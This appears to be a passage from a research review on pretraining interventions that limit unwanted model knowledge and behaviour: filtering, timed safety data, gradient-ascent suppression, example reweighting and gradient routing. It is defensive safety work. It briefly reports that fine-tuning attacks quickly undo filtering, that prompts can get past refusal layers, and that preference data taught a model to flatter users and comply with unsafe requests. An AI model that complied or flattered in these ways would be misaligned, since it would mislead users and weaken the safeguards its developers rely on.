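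After training to refuse medical questions, the models with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. This is evidence against the worry that a model ignorant of a subject can't recognise it well enough to refuse. However, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford argue that refusing only requires telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Their filtered models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, so filtering is unlikely to be much help to a developer who wants a model to refuse one and discuss the other.

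### When to introduce safety data

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a small subset of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests requires no such knowledge and can be learned from almost any text.

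Fine-tuning provides similar evidence. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on a behaviour, removed the top 10% and retrained the model. Except for refusal, the behaviours hardly weakened, and removing the same number of documents at random worked just as well.

The alternative is to keep harmful subjects in the training text but change how the text treats them. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied when to do this by pretraining models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained on text without the harmful documents until the researchers added safety data made from those documents, which they did at the very start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The safety data consisted of harmful requests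 paired with refusals, and rewritten versions of the documents that explain why something is dangerous. In one set of experiments, they also put a warning tag at random places in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the tag when text turned harmful.

Under ordinary decoding, where the model samples each token from the ten most likely, the safest base models were those given safety data starting 20% or 60% of the way through training. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, continuing harmful prompts most often. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, which can weaken safety training, the model given safety data from the 20% point held up best.

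The ranking changes with a decoding method called SafeBeam, which uses the warning tags. It keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. Including the tags from the start worked best under SafeBeam, presumably because the model had longer to learn which text the tag goes with. Probes also separated safe from harmful text best in models trained this way. However, models with a delayed start were better at resisting adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to make a model comply, under SafeBeam. Timing made no clear difference to this resistance under ordinary decoding.

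Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average scores on standard tests were 37.2% for an immediate start, 36.7% for a start at 20%, 35.6% for a start at 60%, and 36.1% for safe text only.

The study's main weakness is that starting earlier also means training on more safety data. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. That shows more is not always better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of when it is introduced. An experiment that held the amount fixed and varied only the starting point would settle the question. For now, I'd rely most on the finding that safe text alone did poorly, since it agrees with what O'Brien and colleagues found for toxic content.

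Delaying filtering seems to make it less effective. Rathi and Radford found that most of its benefit comes early in training, and that masking suppressed medical ability less when it began later.

### Training against the target data during pretraining

Developers can also use documents containing the unwanted knowledge to train against it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the documents they had used to build their blocklist, replacing the content with false information, and mixed the rewritten versions into the data for the last phase of pretraining. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised scores on hazardous questions.

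Glarou and Jaggi use documents that the filter removed, and they leave the text as it is. Their method, DETER, interrupts ordinary pretraining at regular intervals to take a step that makes the model *worse* at predicting target text. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Remove the documents that score highest for medical content, up to 20% of the corpus. Keep the top 5% as target data $\mathcal{D}_F$.
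2. Pretrain on the remaining text as usual.
3. After every $P = 50$ ordinary steps, take $S = 1$ suppression step on a batch from $\mathcal{D}_F$, then carry on.

A suppression step after $t$ steps of pretraining changes the parameters as follows:

$$g_F = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_F(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \mathrm{Opt}(\theta,\ g_F,\ c\,\eta_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{Opt}$ is one ordinary step of the optimiser, $g_F$ is the gradient on the target batch, $\eta_t$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of suppression. If $S$ is larger than 1, the step repeats $S$ times before pretraining resumes. $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the ordinary loss on target text with its sign reversed, so the step performs gradient ascent on the ordinary loss. In the main experiments, suppression began at the first step, with $c = 3$ for the largest model and $c = 5$ for the others. One extra step in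 fifty adds about 2% to the compute.

Glarou and Jaggi compared DETER with document filtering alone, with token filtering, and with RMU applied to the filtered model after pretraining. The table shows losses as differences from an unfiltered model of the same size. The last two columns show how much text from PubMed, a database of medical research, it took to bring each model to the unfiltered model's loss on such text.

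| Parameters | Method | General text loss | General question loss | Biology question loss | Medical question loss | Tokens to regain medical text loss (millions) | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | Filtering | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 113M | Token filtering | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.80 | +2.39 | 0.16 | 1.26 |
| 113M | RMU | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.96 | +3.54 | 0.17 | 1.34 |
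| 113M | DETER | +0.02 | +0.10 | +1.01 | +3.94 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224M | Filtering | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 224M | Token filtering | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.61 | +2.47 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| 224M | RMU | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.78 | +3.61 | 0.17 | 1.43 |
| 224M | DETER | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.73 | +4.19 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521M | Filtering | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 521M | Token filtering | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.72 | +2.61 | 0.18 | 1.50 |
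| 521M | RMU | +0.04 | +0.14 | +1.01 | +5.10 | 0.16 | 1.40 |
| 521M | DETER | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.70 | +4.79 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1,030M | Filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1,030M | Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 | 2.16 |
| 1,030M | RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 | 1.47 |
| 1,030M | DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

At the largest size, DETER needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone, and it did less damage to biology than token filtering or RMU. Applying suppression during pretraining seems to be what matters. When Glarou and Jaggi ran gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining a 521-million-parameter model, the model needed at most 1.06 times as much text as with filtering alone.

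The absolute amounts are tiny, though. At the test's batch size, 2.09 million tokens is about 51 updates, or 0.01% of the pretraining text, and filtering alone was undone after two or three updates. For someone who has the model's weights and some medical articles, the difference in compute would be negligible.

DETER also looks better when measured on medical text than on medical questions, where it and token filtering had converged by the end of the test at both of the larger sizes. When the 521-million-parameter models reached the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text, they had not regained its medical knowledge. Their loss on medical questions was still higher by 1.54 for filtering, 2.34 for token filtering and 2.32 for DETER. The early fine-tuning probably teaches a model the style and vocabulary of medical articles more than their content. This may also help explain why filtered models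 resisted fine-tuning for so much longer in O'Brien and colleagues' tests than they did here.

Glarou and Jaggi tested timing with the number of suppression steps held fixed, a control the safety-data study lacked. Starting suppression later made medical text harder to relearn. At 224 million parameters, the amount needed to relearn it was 4.07 times that for filtering when suppression started immediately, and 6.78 times when it started 60% of the way through training. At 521 million parameters, the late start raised this multiple from 13.53 to 16.01, but it also widened the gap in loss on biology questions between the suppressed and unfiltered models from 0.70 to 1.02. A possible reason is that a network early in training has not yet separated medicine from neighbouring subjects, so suppression affects both, and larger networks separate them sooner. An early start therefore looks better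 for larger models when it is important to preserve performance on neighbouring subjects.

Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for pretraining and suppression. When pretraining and suppression shared the same averages in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57, and the model was no harder to retrain.

All of these results come from models of about a billion parameters or fewer, each pretrained once, with medical knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Nobody has yet combined DETER with token filtering, the obvious next experiment.

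### When the ability also comes from general skill

A model can develop an unwanted ability from documents that the filter correctly kept. This is a bigger problem for hacking than for the details of a particular biological virus, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing it.

The Chinese company Moonshot planned to release the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company reduced the model's hacking ability amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, it did so by removing cyberattack material from the training data.

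The effect of such a cut depends partly on when in training it happens. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and different mainly in its later training. If so, the cut probably didn't remove whatever the base model had learned about attacks in pretraining. The model would also keep its general programming skill, and the filter may have missed some attack material. A score on a hacking test can't show which of these explains any remaining ability. A better test would compare models pretrained with and without the attack material and then given the same training in ordinary programming.

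Rathi and Radford note a related limit in their own method. Their classifier identifies tokens *about* medicine, which is only a proxy for identifying tokens that make a model *better* at medicine. Some influential text may not look medical at all. They also warn that the trend of filtering working better on larger models could reverse if very capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

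Supplying the missing facts is easier still. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking to filtering blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the passage attached. If the passage came from a public search, the model may add little to what a person could find alone. The risk is greater when the model can combine scattered facts that its user could not.

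The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give trusted biologists a filtered model connected to a restricted database, and give everyone else the same model without the database. Rathi and Radford suggest training the dual-use material back into a separate copy for approved users instead. Filtering would then control who gets the knowledge, and both versions would keep the general skill.

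## Reweighting examples to change which internal algorithm forms

Choosing which text to include, and when, can't help if every example is acceptable and the problem is how the model learns to handle them. This was the problem with the small models that learned to form questions, because each training question fitted both the English rule and the crude one. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) propose a way to influence which rule a model learns. They measure how each training example affects the model's internal structure, use this to calculate the example weights that should produce the structure they want, and train again with those weights.

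### From an internal measurement to a change in the data

An observable is a number that depends on a model's parameters and reflects some part of its structure. In their language-model experiment, Wang and Murfet use one observable for each attention head, a unit through which a token draws information from earlier tokens. They hold the rest of the network fixed, vary the head's parameters and record how much the loss rises. A head has a lot of slack if its parameters can change a lot without raising the loss.

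One setting of the parameters reveals little about slack, so they average the observable $\phi_i$ over many settings close to the trained one:

$$\mu_i = \int \phi_i(w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Here $w$ is a setting of the parameters and $p(w \mid D)$ is the posterior, a probability distribution that gives more weight to settings that fit the training data $D$. Researchers can't compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it by running gradient descent with added random noise and using the settings it passes through as samples.

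A susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes when the training data shift slightly towards some source $k$:

$$\chi_{ik} = \frac{\partial \mu_i}{\partial h_k}$$

where $h_k$ is the size of the shift. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied it to small language models.

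Estimating a susceptibility doesn't require retraining the model on shifted data. As Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, the derivative equals a covariance. For a single training example $x$, and up to a constant factor,

$$\chi_{ix} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\ \ell_x - L\big)$$

where $\ell_x$ is the loss on that example and $L$ the average loss. Suppose the sampled settings with a high value of the observable also tend to do unusually badly on $x$. Giving $x$ more weight makes those settings less probable, so the average of the observable falls.

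Some independent evidence suggests that susceptibilities pick up real structure. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used them to sort tokens into 510 interpretable clusters for a 14-million-parameter model, and about half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders.

### A worked example

With several observables and several data sources, the susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$. For small shifts,

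$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$$

The equation on the left predicts how a change in the data will affect the observables. The one on the right gives the data shift for a desired change in the observables. The symbol $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. If many shifts would produce the desired change, it gives the smallest, and if none would, it gives the smallest of those that come closest.

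Take two invented observables, one for copying and one for grammar, and two data sources, forum posts and books:

$$\begin{pmatrix} d\mu_{\text{copying}} \\ d\mu_{\text{grammar}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} dh_{\text{forum}} \\ dh_{\text{books}} \end{pmatrix}$$

A developer wants to lower copying by 0.5 and leave grammar alone. Cutting forum posts by 0.125 would lower copying by the right amount, but it would also lower grammar by 0.25. The inverse gives a better answer:

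$$dh = \frac{1}{10}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.15 \\ +0.10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The developer should cut forum posts slightly more and add some books. Copying then changes by $4(-0.15) + 0.10 = -0.5$ and grammar by $2(-0.15) + 3(0.10) = 0$.

Reweighting cannot reach some targets. If the rows of the matrix were $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$, any change to the data would move grammar exactly twice as much as copying, so no reweighting could lower copying without also lowering grammar. The pseudo-inverse would return a compromise that lowers copying by 0.1 and grammar by 0.2. If the last entry were 2.1 instead of 2, an exact solution would exist, but it would require shifts of −5.25 and +10, and an equation for small changes is unreliable for shifts that large. Before retraining, a developer should check whether the target is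 reachable and how large a shift it needs.

### Why solutions with equal loss are not equally likely

To choose between algorithms, Wang and Murfet use an observable called the local learning coefficient. It measures how tightly a solution constrains the parameters. Around a solution $w^*$, let $\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own. The coefficient is

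$$\lambda(w^*) = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(\epsilon)}$$

Halving the tolerance therefore shrinks the volume by a factor of about $2^{\lambda}$. With one parameter and a loss of $w^2$, the range of acceptable settings has width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving $\epsilon$ divides that width by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. A lower coefficient means a flatter and, in this sense, simpler solution.

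The coefficient is the complexity term in the cost that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assign to a solution, $n L_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*) \log n$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. This cost is also called the free energy. It is minus the logarithm of the solution's share of the posterior, up to smaller terms and a constant that all solutions have in common. For two solutions $A$ and $B$ with the same loss, the terms in $L_n$ cancel and leave

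$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx n^{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}$$

If $B$'s coefficient is higher by 0.5 and there are 200,000 examples, $A$ is about 450 times as probable as $B$. This kind of preference for simple solutions may also partly explain why harmful behavior learned from narrow fine-tuning spreads to other tasks.

The coefficient at each solution depends on the data. Developers can therefore change which solution is more probable by adding examples that raise the unwanted solution's coefficient relative to the other's, even if both solutions already handle those examples correctly.

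### Modulating the induction circuit

An induction circuit lets a language model continue a phrase that has already appeared. In a text that mentions "the cat", the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". It needs attention heads in two layers. A head in the earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token. At the next "the", a head in the later layer uses this information to attend to "cat", which followed the earlier "the", and raises its probability.

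Wang and Murfet studied a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They computed a susceptibility for every head on each token in a large sample of text. The second-largest pattern of variation in the susceptibilities tracked the circuit, with strongly negative values for tokens that continued a repeated phrase. They set the weight of those tokens in the loss to 0, 1, 2 or 4, kept most others at 1, and trained four models from scratch at each setting.

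Weights of 2 and 4 made the circuit form sooner and work more strongly. The ordinary models usually had one head that completed repeated phrases, and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented these heads from forming. In the first run at that weight, the pattern that tracks the circuit accounted for 0.98% of the variation in susceptibilities, compared with 2.96% in the first ordinary run.

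The suppression also changed susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and left the model with the highest loss on ordinary text of the four settings. The higher loss is to be expected, because repeated phrases are common and predicting them reduces loss.

Wang and Murfet describe the effect of down-weighting as "delaying or preventing" the circuit. A developer needs to know which, because a delayed circuit would still form if the same training continued for longer. These runs lasted about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms, so the zero weight probably did prevent it on those data. It may still form if a later stage of training gives repeated phrases their ordinary weight again, since copying would then lower the loss. Training a suppressed model further with ordinary weighting and comparing it with a new model would test this.

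Giving a token a weight of 0 is the same as masking its loss, which Rathi and Radford did for medical tokens. They selected tokens with a topic classifier, while this method uses an internal measurement. A simple search for repeated phrases might have found many of the tokens this method selected.

### Choosing between two bracket-matching algorithms

The harder experiment uses sequences of brackets. A model has to accept properly nested sequences such as `(()())` and reject others. It could check the nesting, or it could just check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. These rules disagree only on sequences such as `())(`, where the counts match but the nesting is wrong. The training data contain no such sequences, so a model can score perfectly in training with either rule. Testing the model on these sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a model that checks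 nesting rejects them.

Wang and Murfet took existing models that had learned one rule or the other and measured how 1,024 training sequences affected the learning coefficient at each solution. To favour nesting, the target is to lower the coefficient $\lambda_N$ of the nesting solution and raise $\lambda_{EQ}$, that of the counting one. If the two rows of $\chi$ are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudo-inverse gives

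$$dh_x \propto \chi^{EQ}_x - \chi^{N}_x$$

so a sequence should get more weight if it raises the counting rule's coefficient by more than the nesting rule's.

The sequences with the largest gaps fell into two types. "Almost nested" sequences, such as `(()())))`, are correct apart from two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences, such as `)()())`, have opening and closing bracket counts that differ by two, and tend to have more closing brackets for much of their length. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding them gives neither rule an advantage in accuracy.

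The researchers generated more sequences of each type and used them to replace ordinary rejected sequences in the 200,000-example training set. They then trained 100 models on each version.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on the coefficients | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | raise $\lambda_N$ | $\lambda_N$ rose, $\lambda_{EQ}$ hardly changed | 0.004 |
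| More "almost equal" | raise $\lambda_{EQ}$ | both fell, $\lambda_N$ by much more | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count. The change eliminated nesting even though the two algorithms agree on every added example. With more "almost equal" sequences, more models learned nesting, but many still did not. A developer would want nesting here, so the method was far better at producing the wrong algorithm than the right one. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to the rarity of "almost nested" sequences. Among 100,000 random sequences, about 500 are "almost nested" and 3,700 are "almost equal", and extra examples of a rarer type probably have more effect.

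The "almost equal" data also worked, but by making nesting simpler, when the researchers had meant to make counting more complex. The gap between the coefficients still moved in the intended direction, which supports the free-energy argument, but the linear prediction of how each coefficient would respond was wrong.

The experiment also relied on the excluded sequences to find models that had learned each rule. Developers often lack such sequences, and a developer who has them could instead add them to the training data with correct labels. Patterning would be most useful where a developer has models with good and bad internal solutions but can't produce training examples that separate them.

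### From small experiments to ordinary training

Developers train with gradient descent, which may not favour the same solutions as the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the two would match if the noise in the gradients stayed constant and was equally strong in every direction. The bracket results suggest that the posterior can be a useful guide without an exact match, at least for tiny models.

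Even a good description of the posterior near one model may not apply to another run. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, briefly changed a training setting at many checkpoints of small networks that were learning modular addition, and recorded how each network's later training responded. Fifteen internal measurements helped to predict differences in response within a run. They also seemed to help match checkpoints from different runs, but 30% of placebo versions did at least as well. Susceptibilities were not among the fifteen, but patterning also applies measurements from one run to another.

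The largest test so far involves a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, wanted it to stop favouring long and heavily formatted answers. Their observables were its losses on three parts of a benchmark: "easy" comparisons, where the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one, "hard" comparisons, where it is the plainer one, and "normal" comparisons, where the styles match. Each training pair $j$ got the weight

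$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The new model was less biased, but its overall score hardly changed.

The reweighting also lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on easy comparisons involving harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The reweighting had given these pairs much less weight, as if they were examples of the length bias. Restoring their weight to 1 reduced the drop to 13.3 points and kept the improvement on hard comparisons. Developers can investigate side effects this way because each weight belongs to a particular example, which is an advantage over changes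 that are harder to inspect.

The same weights also raised accuracy on hard comparisons in smaller and larger models of the same family, by 16.0 and 13.6 points respectively, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. Reusing weights reduces the need to repeat the susceptibility estimates, which took about 2,000 hours on high-end chips. In the induction experiment, estimating susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

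This study provides evidence that reweighting works at a useful scale, but little evidence that it can select internal algorithms, because the study's observables were benchmark losses. The changes in weights were also far too large for the linear theory to guarantee their effects. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. In their view, the theory gives the direction of the change, and its strength has to be found by trial and error.

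In all these experiments, the researchers set the example weights once, before retraining began. Wang and Murfet hope eventually to adjust the data during training, which would require measurements at many points in a run.

### When a structure changes its role

Measuring a part of a network only once is risky because the part can be harmful early in training and necessary later. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed language models as they learned to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears once. Early in training, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters went through a phase when it chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, though it later became almost perfect. Its loss on general text fell steadily throughout, so the usual training curve didn't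 show the problem.

They then replaced the model's activations at the second "John" with activations from a sentence that had a different name in that position. The score below is the model's output for the correct name minus its output for the repeated one, so a positive score means the model rated the correct name higher.

| Checkpoint | Score, unchanged model | Score after replacement | Change |
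|---|---|---|---|
| Low point (step 2,000) | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.953 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −4.123 |

The same disruption helps at the low point and does serious harm at the end of training. Random activations of the same size had almost identical effects, so the new name did not cause them. Early in training, some attention heads copy the repeated name into the answer. Another head later learns to detect the repetition and lower that name's score, but at the low point it gives the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. When Dahiya and Blondin put this head's final parameters into the early model, the model's score rose to +0.849. They saw similar reversals in larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 models and OLMo, although the same circuit did not necessarily cause them.

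A developer who looked only at the early checkpoint might train against whatever carries the repeated name, and could then remove information that the mature model needs. Relying only on a late checkpoint could also mislead. In the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet measured a finished model and applied the resulting example weights from the first training step, which assumes that the data affect the structure in much the same way throughout training. Dahiya and Blondin altered activations and parameters, not the training data, so they have not shown that reweighting would backfire. Their results are still a good reason to measure at several checkpoints and to try an intervention on a short branch of the run first.

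### Predicting what preference data will teach

Patterning needs a trained model to diagnose. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before training on it. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. People may have preferred an answer for its accuracy, but the model can also learn anything else that preferred answers tend to share.

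Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to find which features of the model are active on each answer:

1. Group features that tend to be active together, so that each group $m$ stands for a concept such as refusal or a style of formatting.
2. Group the answer pairs into clusters by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer won.
3. For each pair $i$, compute $u_{i,m}$, which is positive if concept $m$ appears more in the preferred answer and negative if it appears more in the rejected one.
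4. Compare the average inside a cluster $B_k$ with the average over all other pairs:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} \;-\; \frac{1}{N - |B_k|}\sum_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}$$

Here $|B_k|$ is the number of pairs in the cluster and $N$ is the number in the whole dataset. A large positive value is a prediction that training will strengthen the concept in that kind of answer. The comparison with other pairs matters because preferred answers may show more of a concept across the whole dataset, for instance just because they are longer. A variant groups the data by prompt to find behaviours that appear only in certain contexts.

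Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. The method that groups answers accounted for 90% of the variation in how much concepts changed ($R^2 = 0.9$), and the prompt-based variant accounted for 58%. They measured the changes on prompts from the same dataset, so the figures do not measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The method would also help little with the bracket task, where every training example supports both algorithms equally.

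The analysis found problems that few people would have thought to test for. Some preference pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model was easier to talk into giving harmful answers. Others taught the model to flatter people who proposed nonsensical physics theories, although its scores on general tests of flattery barely changed. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the research, also describes a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers included the scene, while the rejected ones were polite refusals.

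Problems were easier to find than to fix. Subtracting a concept's score from the reward improved refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently across four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, while keeping much of the benefit of the training. Behaviours tied to particular prompts were harder to prevent. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of them, including the flattery and the fan fiction, and only the reduction in invented web links was statistically significant. Filtering out the fan-fiction pairs did not stop DPO from strengthening that behaviour. The data for the earlier fine-tuning stage contained a larger cluster of similar stories, so the model had probably learned to write them before DPO. Related examples that the filter left in could then have strengthened the behaviour.

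## Confining a capability to parameters that can be switched off

Filtering and reweighting can both fail when related examples slip through, as when a filter left fan-fiction stories in the data. Developers can instead let a model learn from all the data and control which parameters store the unwanted ability. If the ability is in a known part of the network, they can switch that part off for most users and leave it on for the few they trust.

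### Two kinds of gate

Capability gating means making an ability available in some circumstances and unavailable in others. Developers create a behavioural gate by training the model to respond differently to different requests. The usual example is refusal training, and another is a password lock, where the model shows an ability only if the prompt contains a secret phrase. The parameters behind the ability stay active whenever the model runs, so behavioural gating is a deliberate form of suppression. Roland and colleagues describe refusals, and the classifiers that companies place around a model, as layers on top of knowledge the model still has. A user who gets past these layers with a cleverly worded prompt can access all of that knowledge.

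A structural gate puts a capability in parameters that the developer can set to zero. Once they are zero, no prompt can restore the capability, provided the rest of the network didn't also learn it. Meeting that condition is the main difficulty, because ordinary training spreads knowledge widely across the network.

According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, confining a capability to parameters that can be switched off costs less than filtering. A developer who relies on filtering would have to pretrain two models to offer advanced virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from other customers.

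### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method on which the later work builds. Training normally computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers of the network. Gradient routing places masks along the way. For an activation $a$ and a mask value $m$, the network uses

$$\tilde{a} = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

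where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the mask has no effect on the model's prediction. It only multiplies the gradient by $m$. If $m$ is 1, learning proceeds as usual, and if $m$ is 0, the parameters that produced the activation learn nothing through it. The developer can choose a different mask for each example, or even for each token.

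Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target data were the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about 20% of the total. The procedure has three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons (the simple processing units within a layer) to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in target stories, reduce the learning rate of the original parameters in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
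3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

When every target story had a label, filtering resisted relearning best. Routing did about as well as RMU after a correction for the general damage routing had done. The researchers then removed some of the labels and treated the unlabelled target stories as retain data. Routing now beat filtering, both before and after retraining on 64 target stories. But it also raised the loss on retain stories, and this loss rose further as they routed more data.

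They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Ablating the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it had damaged the whole model. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of this damage. After further training on two biology documents, the loss on biology text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. This difference barely changed when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the neurons had learned more than how to predict those particular words. However, an increase of 0.18 is modest, and training on two documents is a very weak test of relearning.

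### Which data update which parameters

Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking (SGTM), published in December 2025, to isolate the target knowledge more strictly and do less damage to the rest of the model. They reserve a small part of every layer for the target data, typically one of 32 attention heads and 64 of several thousand neurons. Call these the designated parameters, $\theta_D$, and the rest the general parameters, $\theta_G$. The training data fall into three classes:

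| Data | Parameters used to make the prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled target data | all | designated only |
| Unlabelled data | all | all |
| Labelled retain data | general only | general only |

For labelled target data, the method computes every gradient normally and then discards those for the general parameters:

$$(\nabla_{\theta_D}\mathcal{L},\ \nabla_{\theta_G}\mathcal{L}) \;\rightarrow\; (\nabla_{\theta_D}\mathcal{L},\ 0)$$

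The 2024 version masks gradients at the activations, which also changes the gradients of parameters further back in the network. It also lets target data update some of the weights that survive ablation. These differences mattered a lot. When Shilov and colleagues tried the 2024 version on Wikipedia, its losses at the end of training were about the same as those of a filtered model 20% of the way through training.

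On labelled retain data, the designated parameters are set to zero while the model makes its prediction, so the general parameters learn to work without them. Ablating the designated parameters after training therefore puts the model in a condition it was already trained in.

### Why unlabelled target examples end up in the same place

An unlabelled target example updates all the parameters, yet most of what the model learns from it ends up in the designated ones. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one of their experiments, they routed the gradients for a single token, "California", to one dimension of the activations of a 303-million-parameter model. Afterwards, the tokens most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed the gradients for those tokens.

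The proposed explanation is that labelled examples first build useful features in the designated region. These features are also active on related unlabelled examples and improve the predictions there. That leaves less error for the other parameters to correct, so they are less likely to learn the same thing.

A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose the right output for some biological fact is 1, and the model's output is $g + d$, where $g$ comes from the general parameters and $d$ from the designated ones. Both start at 0, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - g - d)^2$. Each update then adds $\eta\,(1 - g - d)$ to every number it is allowed to change. A labelled example changes only $d$, while an unlabelled one changes both. If half the examples have labels, $d$ receives two updates for every one that $g$ receives, and training ends at

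$$d = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad g = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

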